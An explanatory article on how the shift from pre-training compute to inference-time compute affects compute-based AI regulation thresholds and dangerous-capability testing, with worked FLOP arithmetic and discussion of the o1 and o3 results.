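# From pre-training compute to inference-time compute: what the shift means for AI safety thresholds and capability tests

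## What training compute and inference compute are

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does. AI researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is all the compute used to produce a model, and inference compute (also called test-time compute) is the compute used to run the finished model on a task. For years, language models improved mainly because developers used more training compute. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, a growing share of the improvement has come from inference compute.

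A language model consists of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. It processes text as pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. Given some text, the model uses its parameters to calculate how likely each possible next token is. To write an answer, it produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

### From pre-training to deployment

Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most compute. The model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence for post-training, in which developers first fine-tune the model on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model tries tasks and the algorithm adjusts it towards the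 attempts that score well. Once the model is deployed, its parameters normally stay fixed, and all further compute goes into answering requests.

RL makes training compute and inference compute harder to separate, because a model has to generate attempts before they can be scored. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the compute for an RL run into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the parameters. Generating attempts is the same operation as inference, and so is scoring them when a second model does it. All of this still counts as training compute, since it goes into producing the model. The coding-tool company Cursor reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it had scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training had used more compute than pre-training that model.

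Companies also use a great deal of compute on trial runs, synthetic data and models they decide not to release, none of which is counted toward any released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs, including post-training, took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, over slightly later periods, the shares were about 12% and 23%. These are shares of money, not FLOP. Because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, final runs' shares of FLOP are probably somewhat higher.

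A company's total spending on inference for all its users can approach its spending on training. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025, and $2.7 billion on inference. Inference for a single task costs far less than training.

### The arithmetic

The usual estimates go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token for this "forward pass". Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a change in each parameter would change the error, and which costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes 6N FLOP per training token. With D for the number of training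 tokens and T for the number of tokens the model processes on a task:

- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N × T

A model with 70 billion parameters might be trained on 15 trillion tokens. Both figures are realistic. Meta trained its Llama 3 family on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Profiling and optimization of multi-card GPU machine learning jobs* (2025). Training the model would take 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eighty times as much.

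If the finished model processes 50 million tokens while working on one hard task, the whole task takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the training compute. Each token takes 2 × 70 billion, or 140 billion FLOP, which is the figure that *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives for a forward pass at this size. Testers do allow this many tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute set limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), with 50 million for a set of hacking exercises.

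The number of parameters appears in both formulas, so dividing inference compute by training compute cancels it and leaves T / 3D. A task therefore uses as much compute as the training run only when the model processes three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the example model, that means 45 trillion tokens, or about 900,000 tasks of 50 million tokens each. A short chat exchange of 500 tokens takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, and multiplying that by 100,000 still gives only about a millionth of the training compute.

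### What the approximation leaves out

Both formulas leave out most of the cost of attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. That cost grows with the length of the context, which is all the text the model is taking into account. In 2020 the cost was small. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, left attention out of its totals because it typically took less than 10% of the compute. Kaplan and colleagues worked mostly with contexts of 1,024 tokens. In their fuller formula, the attention term as a fraction of 2N equals the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). For a width of 8,192, a context of 1,024 tokens adds about 1%. At roughly 98,000 tokens, a length that long agent runs often reach, the attention term is as large as 2N itself, so the simple formula counts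 only half the cost of each new token.

Caching, by contrast, can make compute estimates based on token counts too high. A model can store its intermediate results for text it has already processed and reuse them. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) therefore counts one full pass over the prompt and then only the additional work for each new token. Many token counts don't adjust for this. If an agent makes 200 calls and each includes the same 100,000 tokens of history, that history adds up to 20 million input tokens, but with caching the model fully processes it only once. A "50-million-token task" with mostly repeated input can thus require far less than 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

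A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses N for the number of parameters active per token. A model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, then takes about as much compute per token to run as an ordinary model with 40 billion parameters. The ratio T / 3D does not change, because both formulas use the smaller N.

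The estimates are still useful. They are accurate to within a small factor for training but less accurate for long agent runs, because a token count alone does not distinguish cached input from new input.

### Ways to spend inference compute

The simplest way to use more inference compute is a longer chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Any model will do this to some extent if the prompt asks for it. A reasoning model is trained, usually with RL, to do it at length, and may try an approach, find a mistake and go back.

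Another way is to run the model several times on the same problem and pick an answer, either by majority vote or by having a checker select the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which researchers call pass@k. With p at 5%, fourteen attempts give a 51% chance and a hundred give more than 99%. With p at 0.01%, a hundred attempts give only a 1% chance, and reaching 50% takes nearly 7,000. So once the easier problems are solved, each further problem often needs exponentially more compute, according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026).

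Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer. A machine can test a program or check a proof, but many questions have no such test. A majority vote needs no checker, but it fails whenever the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

In an agent run, the model uses tools. It writes code, executes it, reads the error message and tries again, perhaps for hundreds of steps. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) distinguishes this from the methods above by the source of the information. Longer reasoning and repeated sampling use only the prompt and what is already stored in the model's parameters, while a test runner or a search index returns information from outside the model. Long runs eventually exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. McFadyen and colleagues handled this with compaction, in which the software replaced earlier turns with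 a summary the model had written once the context passed 130,000 tokens.

Several agents can also share a task. One copy of a model might divide up the work while others carry out the parts or check the results. Every copy processes its own tokens, so the total compute is the sum across all copies. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports 1.56 billion tokens across its experiments with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and about 2.18 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which matches 2 × N × T.

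All these methods combine serial and parallel scaling. Serial scaling puts the extra compute into one longer attempt, where later steps can build on earlier ones. Parallel scaling divides it among separate attempts, which can run at the same time but cannot use each other's results. A budget of 50 million tokens could cover one run of that length or ten runs of 5 million.

Whether serial or parallel scaling is better depends on the measure. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that, on a set of competition mathematics problems, serial scaling needed fewer tokens for a given accuracy, but parallel scaling could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster in elapsed time. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found that parallel scaling did better even with the same number of tokens. However, it counted parallel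 scaling as successful if any attempt contained the right answer, and its serial method was to ask the model repeatedly to revise its work. It also notes that one long attempt uses more compute for attention than several short ones with the same total number of tokens.

Reasoning models differ in how many tokens they need to reach a given accuracy, so using more tokens does not guarantee a better result. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, compared DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a mathematics competition. The models' accuracy was within about three percentage points of each other, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

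### Tests, budgets and logarithmic axes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way so that people can compare models. A dangerous-capability evaluation uses similar methods to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tests hacking ability with 71 short challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and a long simulated attack with 32 milestones. Developers and some laws require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Dangerous-capability evaluations supply much of the evidence about whether a model has reached one.

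A test's result depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance. They choose the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the number of tokens each attempt may use. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have run out of attempts or tokens. McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods deliberately simple and describe the performance they elicited as a lower bound.

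Most published results come from fixed-budget evaluations, which report one score at one limit on tokens, time or money. A capability curve instead plots the score against the inference compute allowed. The curve reaches a plateau where more compute no longer raises the score.

Such curves nearly always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, so the step from 1 million tokens to 10 million is as wide as the step from 10 million to 100 million. A straight line on such a chart means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Suppose a model scores 40% with 1 million tokens, 50% with 10 million and 60% with 100 million. The first ten-point gain took 9 million extra tokens and the second took 90 million. On an ordinary axis, the same results would look like a curve that flattens early. Both charts are correct,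 but the logarithmic one makes it easier to see whether a well-funded user could still improve performance by buying more compute, while the ordinary one shows more clearly how much extra compute each gain takes.

Governments that wanted a simple measure of risk chose compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. The example model was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, as cited in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). It stays below the threshold whether a user runs it for 500 tokens or 50 million. A fixed-budget test likewise gives it one score, at the budget the testers chose. Both practices made sense while capability depended mostly on training. What should happen to those rules and tests when inference compute also increases capability?

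## 2020 to mid-2024: training compute becomes the measure of risk

Governments wrote the first compute thresholds in 2023 and 2024. By then researchers had several years of evidence that more training compute produced better models, but much less evidence about inference compute. Much of the case for training compute came from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs.

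### What the scaling laws found

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a corresponding factor. For a run that divides its compute C well between parameters and data, they found:

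- loss ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05, where C₀ is a constant

Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. These returns are small, but the relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and details such as the network's depth or width made little difference. The relation is empirical, however. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the slope can differ between experimental settings, so a scaling law is reliable only near the range where researchers measured it.

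Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D). Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times the budget should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how strongly each training step changes the parameters. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for all its runs, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

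Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that shows why balance matters:

- loss ≈ E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable, and A, B, α and β are constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more data. A developer who increases only N soon gains little, because the third term stays the same.

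To test their result, DeepMind researchers trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. Two models with equal training compute could therefore differ considerably in capability.

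This did little to weaken compute as a predictor, because other developers could copy the better recipe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter. Some developers then deliberately went far above that ratio. The 70-billion-parameter example model in the previous section uses more than 200 tokens per parameter. Its developer spends more on training than the rule recommends for that level of performance, but gets a smaller model that is cheaper to run. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) took the strong results of such models as a challenge to the Chinchilla rule. It reported a preliminary finding that performance depends mostly on total compute, however the developer divides it between parameters and data.

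If that is right, a developer can predict a lot about a model from a single number before training starts. The developer chooses N and D in advance, so it can calculate the compute and use the scaling law to estimate the loss. However, the law does not give the chance that the model can write working malware or help somebody make a pathogen.

### The case for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler (2024) described how training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. Because each correlation is imperfect, they called compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They still defended using it, because a regulator has to decide which models to examine before anybody knows what those models can do.

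A regulator can ask for a compute estimate before training begins, whereas a capability test requires a model. Capability tests are also expensive, their results are inconclusive when a model fails, and a developer can choose or game them. Compute is harder to manipulate, since a developer that uses less of it with the same algorithms will generally get a weaker model. Companies that rent out chips can also check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model's design or data.

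Another argument for a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations was that the cost of training would keep most start-ups and university groups below it, so they would not need a special exemption. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million at 10²⁶, using a rental price they described as rather optimistic.

They wanted the threshold to work only as an initial filter. A model above it would come to the regulator's attention and be tested, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. If the tests showed little danger, the developer could drop precautions it had already taken. Other areas of law use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, although a platform's size does not show how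 harmful it is. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues likewise treated a threshold as a trigger for scrutiny, and said it needed a mechanism for updating.

A compute threshold works as a filter if the models most likely to be dangerous are above it. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary in the AI news publication Transformer, argued that they would be. It conceded that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but said the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first.

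Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because the scaling laws described pre-training and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The highest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, and remeasuring every version would be a burden. In 2024, leaving out post-training made little difference to the total, though it would matter more for later models such as Cursor's.

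Heim and Koessler left it out but still accounted for its effects. They cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as five to twenty times more training compute, so they wanted regulators to set the threshold based on finished products such as ChatGPT. They also suggested that regulators might add a safety margin of about an order of magnitude for future techniques. They did not expect these techniques to let a model "leapfrog" others that had used orders of magnitude more pre-training compute.

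### The thresholds in law

Some AI companies had supported the idea early. Pistillo and colleagues cite a May 2023 proposal by OpenAI's leaders for a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute. The same month, Microsoft suggested that a compute threshold might be the best option then available.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, set the first threshold. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³. Companies had to tell the government if they were training or planning to train such a model. They also had to report how they protected its parameters from theft and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The order did not require companies to run these tests, though Heim and Koessler thought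 the reporting duty would push them to. As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 with a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

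A provider may rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold. A recital of the Act (an explanatory passage before the legal articles) includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the compute total, which is broader than the count Heim and Koessler recommended. The total excludes the compute people use to run the model after deployment.

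Heim and Koessler see the EU and US thresholds as different policies. In mid-2024, the EU threshold covered frontier models, probably including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, while the US threshold was for models that did not exist yet. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, fast enough to cover the tenfold gap between the thresholds in about 20 months. Grok 4 was later trained with about five times the compute of the US threshold.

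California nearly adopted its own threshold. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 to place safety duties on developers of "covered models". The first version defined these by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the federal order. The version that passed the legislature added a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

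### Compute triggers in company policies

AI companies also used compute to decide when to repeat their own safety tests. They measured it as effective compute, which takes better training methods into account. For example, if a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP performs as well as one that would have needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the company's older methods, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler thought effective compute was a better guide to risk than raw compute but too hard for a regulator to measure, because it depends on which performance test the company chooses and on details the company keeps secret.

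Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023, committed the company to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. Anthropic would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The policy defined levels of danger called AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing training if a model approached a level whose safeguards were not ready.

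Anthropic paired the fourfold testing interval with a sixfold safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become a real concern. A model that narrowly avoided triggering a test could then reach up to four times its effective compute by the next test and still be within the buffer. This calculation depends on capability rising with effective compute at a fairly predictable rate, which Anthropic proposed to track partly through the model's loss.

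OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, used a smaller multiple. OpenAI said it would run evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework also used effective compute, according to Heim and Koessler.

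Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI thought that training alone determined a model's risk. Anthropic's definition of its third safety level included models that would become dangerous with further work, including prompting and tool use, costing less than 1% of the training cost. If a deployed model proved more capable than tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. But a user could give a finished model a hundred times more tokens without setting off either company's compute trigger, because effective compute measures how a model was made. Both companies have since replaced these documents. OpenAI did so in April 2025, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

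### Objections before o1

The most detailed criticism came from Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she concluded that existing compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Part of the evidence was that small models kept overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily beat Falcon, an older model with 180 billion. Hooker attributed this to better data, better training methods and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

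These comparisons count parameters rather than training compute, so they are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem. A small model can be trained with a lot of compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the 5.76 × 10²³ used for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. But better data and methods lower the compute needed for a given capability, as Heim and Koessler agreed, so models trained at a fixed threshold become more capable each year.

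Hooker also pointed out that training FLOP leave out compute spent after training, such as on chain-of-thought reasoning, sampling many answers and choosing the best, or giving a model whole books to read along with a question. Hooker cited the same range of five to twenty for the gains as Heim and Koessler, but drew the opposite conclusion. If such gains are available, a developer or user can change a model's risk considerably without increasing the training compute figure used in the law. Heim and Koessler could answer that most models get these gains, so the ones with the most training compute stay ahead.

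Hooker thought the scaling laws were a weaker basis for policy than their regularity suggested. They had held up for loss, but results for particular abilities were often irregular. Code generation improved fairly predictably with compute, while some other skills appeared suddenly or followed no clear curve. Many of the published laws were also based on fewer than a hundred models. To predict at what point a model becomes useful for making weapons, a government needs a long-range forecast for a specific task, which is the kind researchers were worst at making. Hooker found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number.

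The rules also did not specify how to count compute for mixture-of-experts models, or for products that combine several models, each below the threshold. The US order set a lower threshold for models trained primarily on biological data, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data under half of the total. One biological model had already exceeded that threshold by a factor of six, without any obvious jump in danger.

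Hooker proposed a relative threshold. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for the specific risks they worried about, and examine roughly the top 5 to 10%. The EU similarly defines its poverty line as 60% of median income. Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds* made similar recommendations to policymakers.

Heim and Koessler replied in an August 2024 revision of their paper. They accepted that compute was a poor measure of risk, but said Hooker had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, which was to pick out models for closer examination. A filter of that kind doesn't have to measure risk precisely. They also noted that both the US order and the EU Act already provided for updating the thresholds. An index based on capability tests could not serve the same purpose, because nobody can run those tests before the model exists.

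This is a good answer for harmless models above the compute threshold, whose developers only have to do some reporting and testing, but it is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, which may never reach the second stage. The EU Commission's power to classify such models helps only if someone has noticed them.

### Two assumptions

The thresholds depended on two assumptions. One was that a model's capability is fixed when training ends, so regulators and testers can examine it once and rely on the result. The other was that training compute ranks models by capability, so the most dangerous ones are above the threshold. Few people held either assumption without qualification. Heim and Koessler allowed for gains after training but expected them to be limited, and they knew of low-compute models that might be dangerous.

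The assumptions can fail separately. If every model improved equally when users gave it more inference compute, capability would no longer be fixed at the end of training, but the models' capability ranking would stay the same and a training-compute threshold could still identify the right ones. The ranking fails only if a model with less training compute can overtake one with more, for instance because its users give it more inference compute or because it makes better use of the extra tokens.

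Heim and Koessler thought the link between training compute and risk might weaken as the field changed, but they expected this to happen gradually. OpenAI released o1 the month after they revised their paper.

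## Late 2024: o1 and o3 score higher by thinking longer

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and published test results for o1, a stronger version that was not ready yet. Researchers already knew that a model often does better when it writes out its steps or makes several attempts. But o1 was new in that OpenAI had trained it to make good use of a long chain of thought, and that its accuracy kept rising as it spent more compute on an answer.

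### Training a reasoning model

OpenAI gave only an outline of its method in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It said that it had used large-scale RL to improve the model's chain of thought, but did not describe the problems, the checks or the rewards. Other developers, including DeepSeek, later published fuller accounts of how they trained their own reasoning models. The usual procedure starts from a pre-trained model and repeats four steps:

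1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known numerical answer or coding tasks with automatic tests.
2. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing a chain of thought and then an answer. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
3. The program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
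4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are correct, the average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the algorithm, each correct attempt counts as 0.75 above average and each wrong one as 0.25 below, and these numbers set the direction and size of the adjustment. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time.

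The reward depends on the final answer, so the algorithm reinforces whatever tended to come before correct answers. On hard problems, an attempt is more likely to succeed if the model checks its steps or gives up on an approach that isn't working. These habits become more common during training, and because they take extra tokens, the chains of thought get longer. OpenAI reported that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one failed. *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the AI Alignment Forum, described this as implicit search, because the model explores possible solutions within its chain of thought instead of relying on a separate program to do so.

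The training mattered more than the number of attempts. OpenAI reported that on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, its earlier model GPT-4o got 9.3% of the answers right with one attempt per problem and 13.4% by majority vote among 64 attempts. o1 got 74.4% with one attempt per problem. Each o1 attempt probably used many more tokens than a GPT-4o attempt, but even with 64 attempts GPT-4o scored 61 points lower.

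The improvement was also uneven. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, where answers are often easy to check, but not for some writing tasks.

### What the two charts showed

OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME with one attempt per problem. Accuracy rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning in the first chart, and with the compute the trained model used to answer in the second. Both charts had a logarithmic horizontal axis, and the points in each lay close to a straight line.

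The first chart is about training compute, and only the second is about inference compute. Their horizontal axes probably cover very different amounts. A reader commented under *o1 a technical primer* that a company can afford to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, which it does once, but could not spend anything like that on each question. The similar shapes of the lines therefore do not mean that a FLOP of inference is worth as much as a FLOP of training.

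The philosopher Toby Ord thought many people had misread the charts. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, he explained that a straight line on such a chart has the form:

- score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute, so gaining g points takes 10^(g/b) times as much compute, whatever the starting amount. With a logarithmic horizontal axis, a straight line means that compute grows exponentially as the score rises steadily, and Ord called these returns disappointing. The more familiar straight lines on charts of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, show exponential progress because their vertical axis is logarithmic.

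Nobody outside OpenAI could calculate b from the charts, because the compute axes had no numbers on them. OpenAI's other AIME results allow a rough calculation, although they come from more attempts rather than longer thinking. o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt and 83.3% by majority vote among 64. It gained 8.9 points for 64 times the compute, or about 4.9 points for each factor of ten. If the trend continued, another 8.9 points would take another factor of 64, or 4,096 attempts. At an assumed 10 cents per attempt, one exam problem would cost 10 cents with one attempt, $6.40 with 64, and about $410 with 4,096.

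OpenAI reached 93% by using a trained scoring model to rank 1,000 attempts. This better way of choosing among answers replaced some of the extra compute that majority voting would have needed to reach the same score. Voting might not have reached it at all, because it fails wherever a wrong answer is the most common one.

Ord also asked whether o1 did any better than brute force, meaning running an ordinary model over and over. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper he cited, tested brute force with up to thousands of attempts per problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The success rate also rose in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, from about 20% to 80%. The shape of OpenAI's chart is therefore no evidence that o1 used its compute cleverly. Ord guessed that it did, since OpenAI had taken so long to develop it, but he thought the published data could not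 settle the question.

Ord wanted developers to plot several systems' scores over the same range of compute. If a new model's curve has only shifted left, the model reaches each score with less compute, by a constant factor, which he did not consider great progress. He thought a steeper curve or a higher plateau would be more impressive. On a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, human experts' scores rose more steeply with extra time than the scores of the models available in 2024.

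Exponential costs are less of an obstacle, however, when the starting price is low, and that price can fall quickly. If an answer costs 5 cents, three tenfold increases bring it to $50, which many users would pay for an answer they really needed. If it starts at $5,000, the same increases bring it to $5 million.

### o3 on ARC-AGI

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced results for its next model, o3, which gave the clearest early example of how much a score could depend on spending. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. People find most of the puzzles easy. Two human testers scored 97% and 98% on its private tasks, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*. The best score by a language model had risen from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% for GPT-4o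 in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). o1 scored between 25% and 32%, depending on its setting.

The foundation ran o3 at two levels of compute on 100 puzzles that were not public:

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | about 335,000 | about 57 million |
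| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The higher setting used about 172 times as much compute and scored 11.8 points higher, or roughly 5.3 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Each sample was about 56,000 tokens long at both settings, so nearly all the extra compute went into parallel scaling.

The ratio of 172 is more reliable than the dollar figures, which ARC Prize had to estimate from the prices of other models because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize first estimated that the higher setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle. In 2025 it thought the cost might be closer to $30,000, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported, and that December it revised the estimate to $4,560. All three estimates are far more than the roughly $5 that ARC Prize had paid people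 to solve a puzzle.

ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough and said no amount of extra compute would have let GPT-4 match it. Ord was more cautious because nobody had published results for o1 and o3 at the same cost, and o3's higher setting used more than a thousand times as much inference compute as o1's lowest. OpenAI had also trained this o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Ord still thought o3 was probably better than o1 for a given cost, but could not tell by how much.

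ARC Prize had some evidence that the benchmark was becoming easier for other systems too. A combination of low-compute programs from its own competition could score 81% on a private set of puzzles. This makes o3's score weaker evidence of general reasoning, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two settings, since both used the same model on the same puzzles.

Costs fell much faster than Ord forecast. He assumed that the cost of a given result would fall about fourfold each year, and estimated that o3's high-compute performance would take about five years to become economical. On 31 July 2026, just over 19 months after the o3 test, ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* listed a score of 89.0% at $0.02 per puzzle, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the estimated cost of o3's 87.5%. By November 2026 the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached 98.5%, according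 to ARC Prize's *Results*, so the benchmark no longer separates them.

A regulator in December 2024 could easily have dismissed a capability that cost thousands of dollars per task as too expensive to matter. On ARC-AGI-1, that judgment would have been right for less than two years. This one benchmark may exaggerate the general trend, particularly if developers have trained their models on similar puzzles.

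### The reported slowdown in pre-training

o1 and o3 appeared at a time when many people believed that pre-training was running out of steam. In November 2024, Reuters and other news organisations reported that larger pre-training runs were bringing smaller improvements than AI companies had hoped for. An article about o3 the next month, *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, described the industry as coming to terms with slower progress in 2024 than in 2023. Ord wrote in January 2025 that the scaling of training had run into challenges since GPT-4, and that no one had yet released a much larger model.

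These accounts mix two claims. One is that developers had trained much larger models and found them disappointing. The other is that they had not managed to train or release such models, perhaps for lack of chips, data or money. Only the first would count against the scaling laws, and only if the models had improved less than the laws predict. Under those laws, steady gains had always required exponentially growing compute, as Ord said of inference.

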